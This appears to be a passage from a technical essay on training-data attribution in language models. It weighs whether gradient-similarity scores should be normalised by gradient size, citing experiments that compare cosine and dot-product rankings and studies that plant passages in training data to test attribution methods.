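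Dividing by the norm can work better even when the goal is to measure effects. In TrackStar's tests, it found passages that raised the probability of the answer more. *CompassPlay* (2026) found something similar when it rewarded a model for proposing training problems whose gradients matched a reference gradient. On problems unlike those used in training, the dot product led at first, but the cosine finished ahead (48.1% against 45.2%). The cosine also finished ahead on familiar problems (58.3% against 56.0%). Each method was run only once.

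*Small edits, large models* (2026) avoids the conflict by using both kinds of score on the same 72 documents. It uses TrackStar to find the documents that match a query and MAGIC to estimate the effect of removing each document.

Critics who call the norm a nuisance need evidence that the examples it raises in the ranking are worse matches by a standard that doesn't depend on gradients, such as a planted source or people's judgements. Hammoudeh and Lowd's planted zeros provide this evidence for groups of easily learned examples.

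Defenders of the norm need to show that a score predicts the results of retraining better with the norm than without it, and better than the norm alone. They also need to separate the effect of a gradient's size from the effect of the example's content. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) inserted passages about either real or invented subjects into a model's training data. The two kinds of passage changed the whole batch's gradient by the same amount to within 0.14%, so the size of that change can't explain a difference in their effects. Separating size from content also requires comparing examples whose gradients point in the same direction but differ in length.
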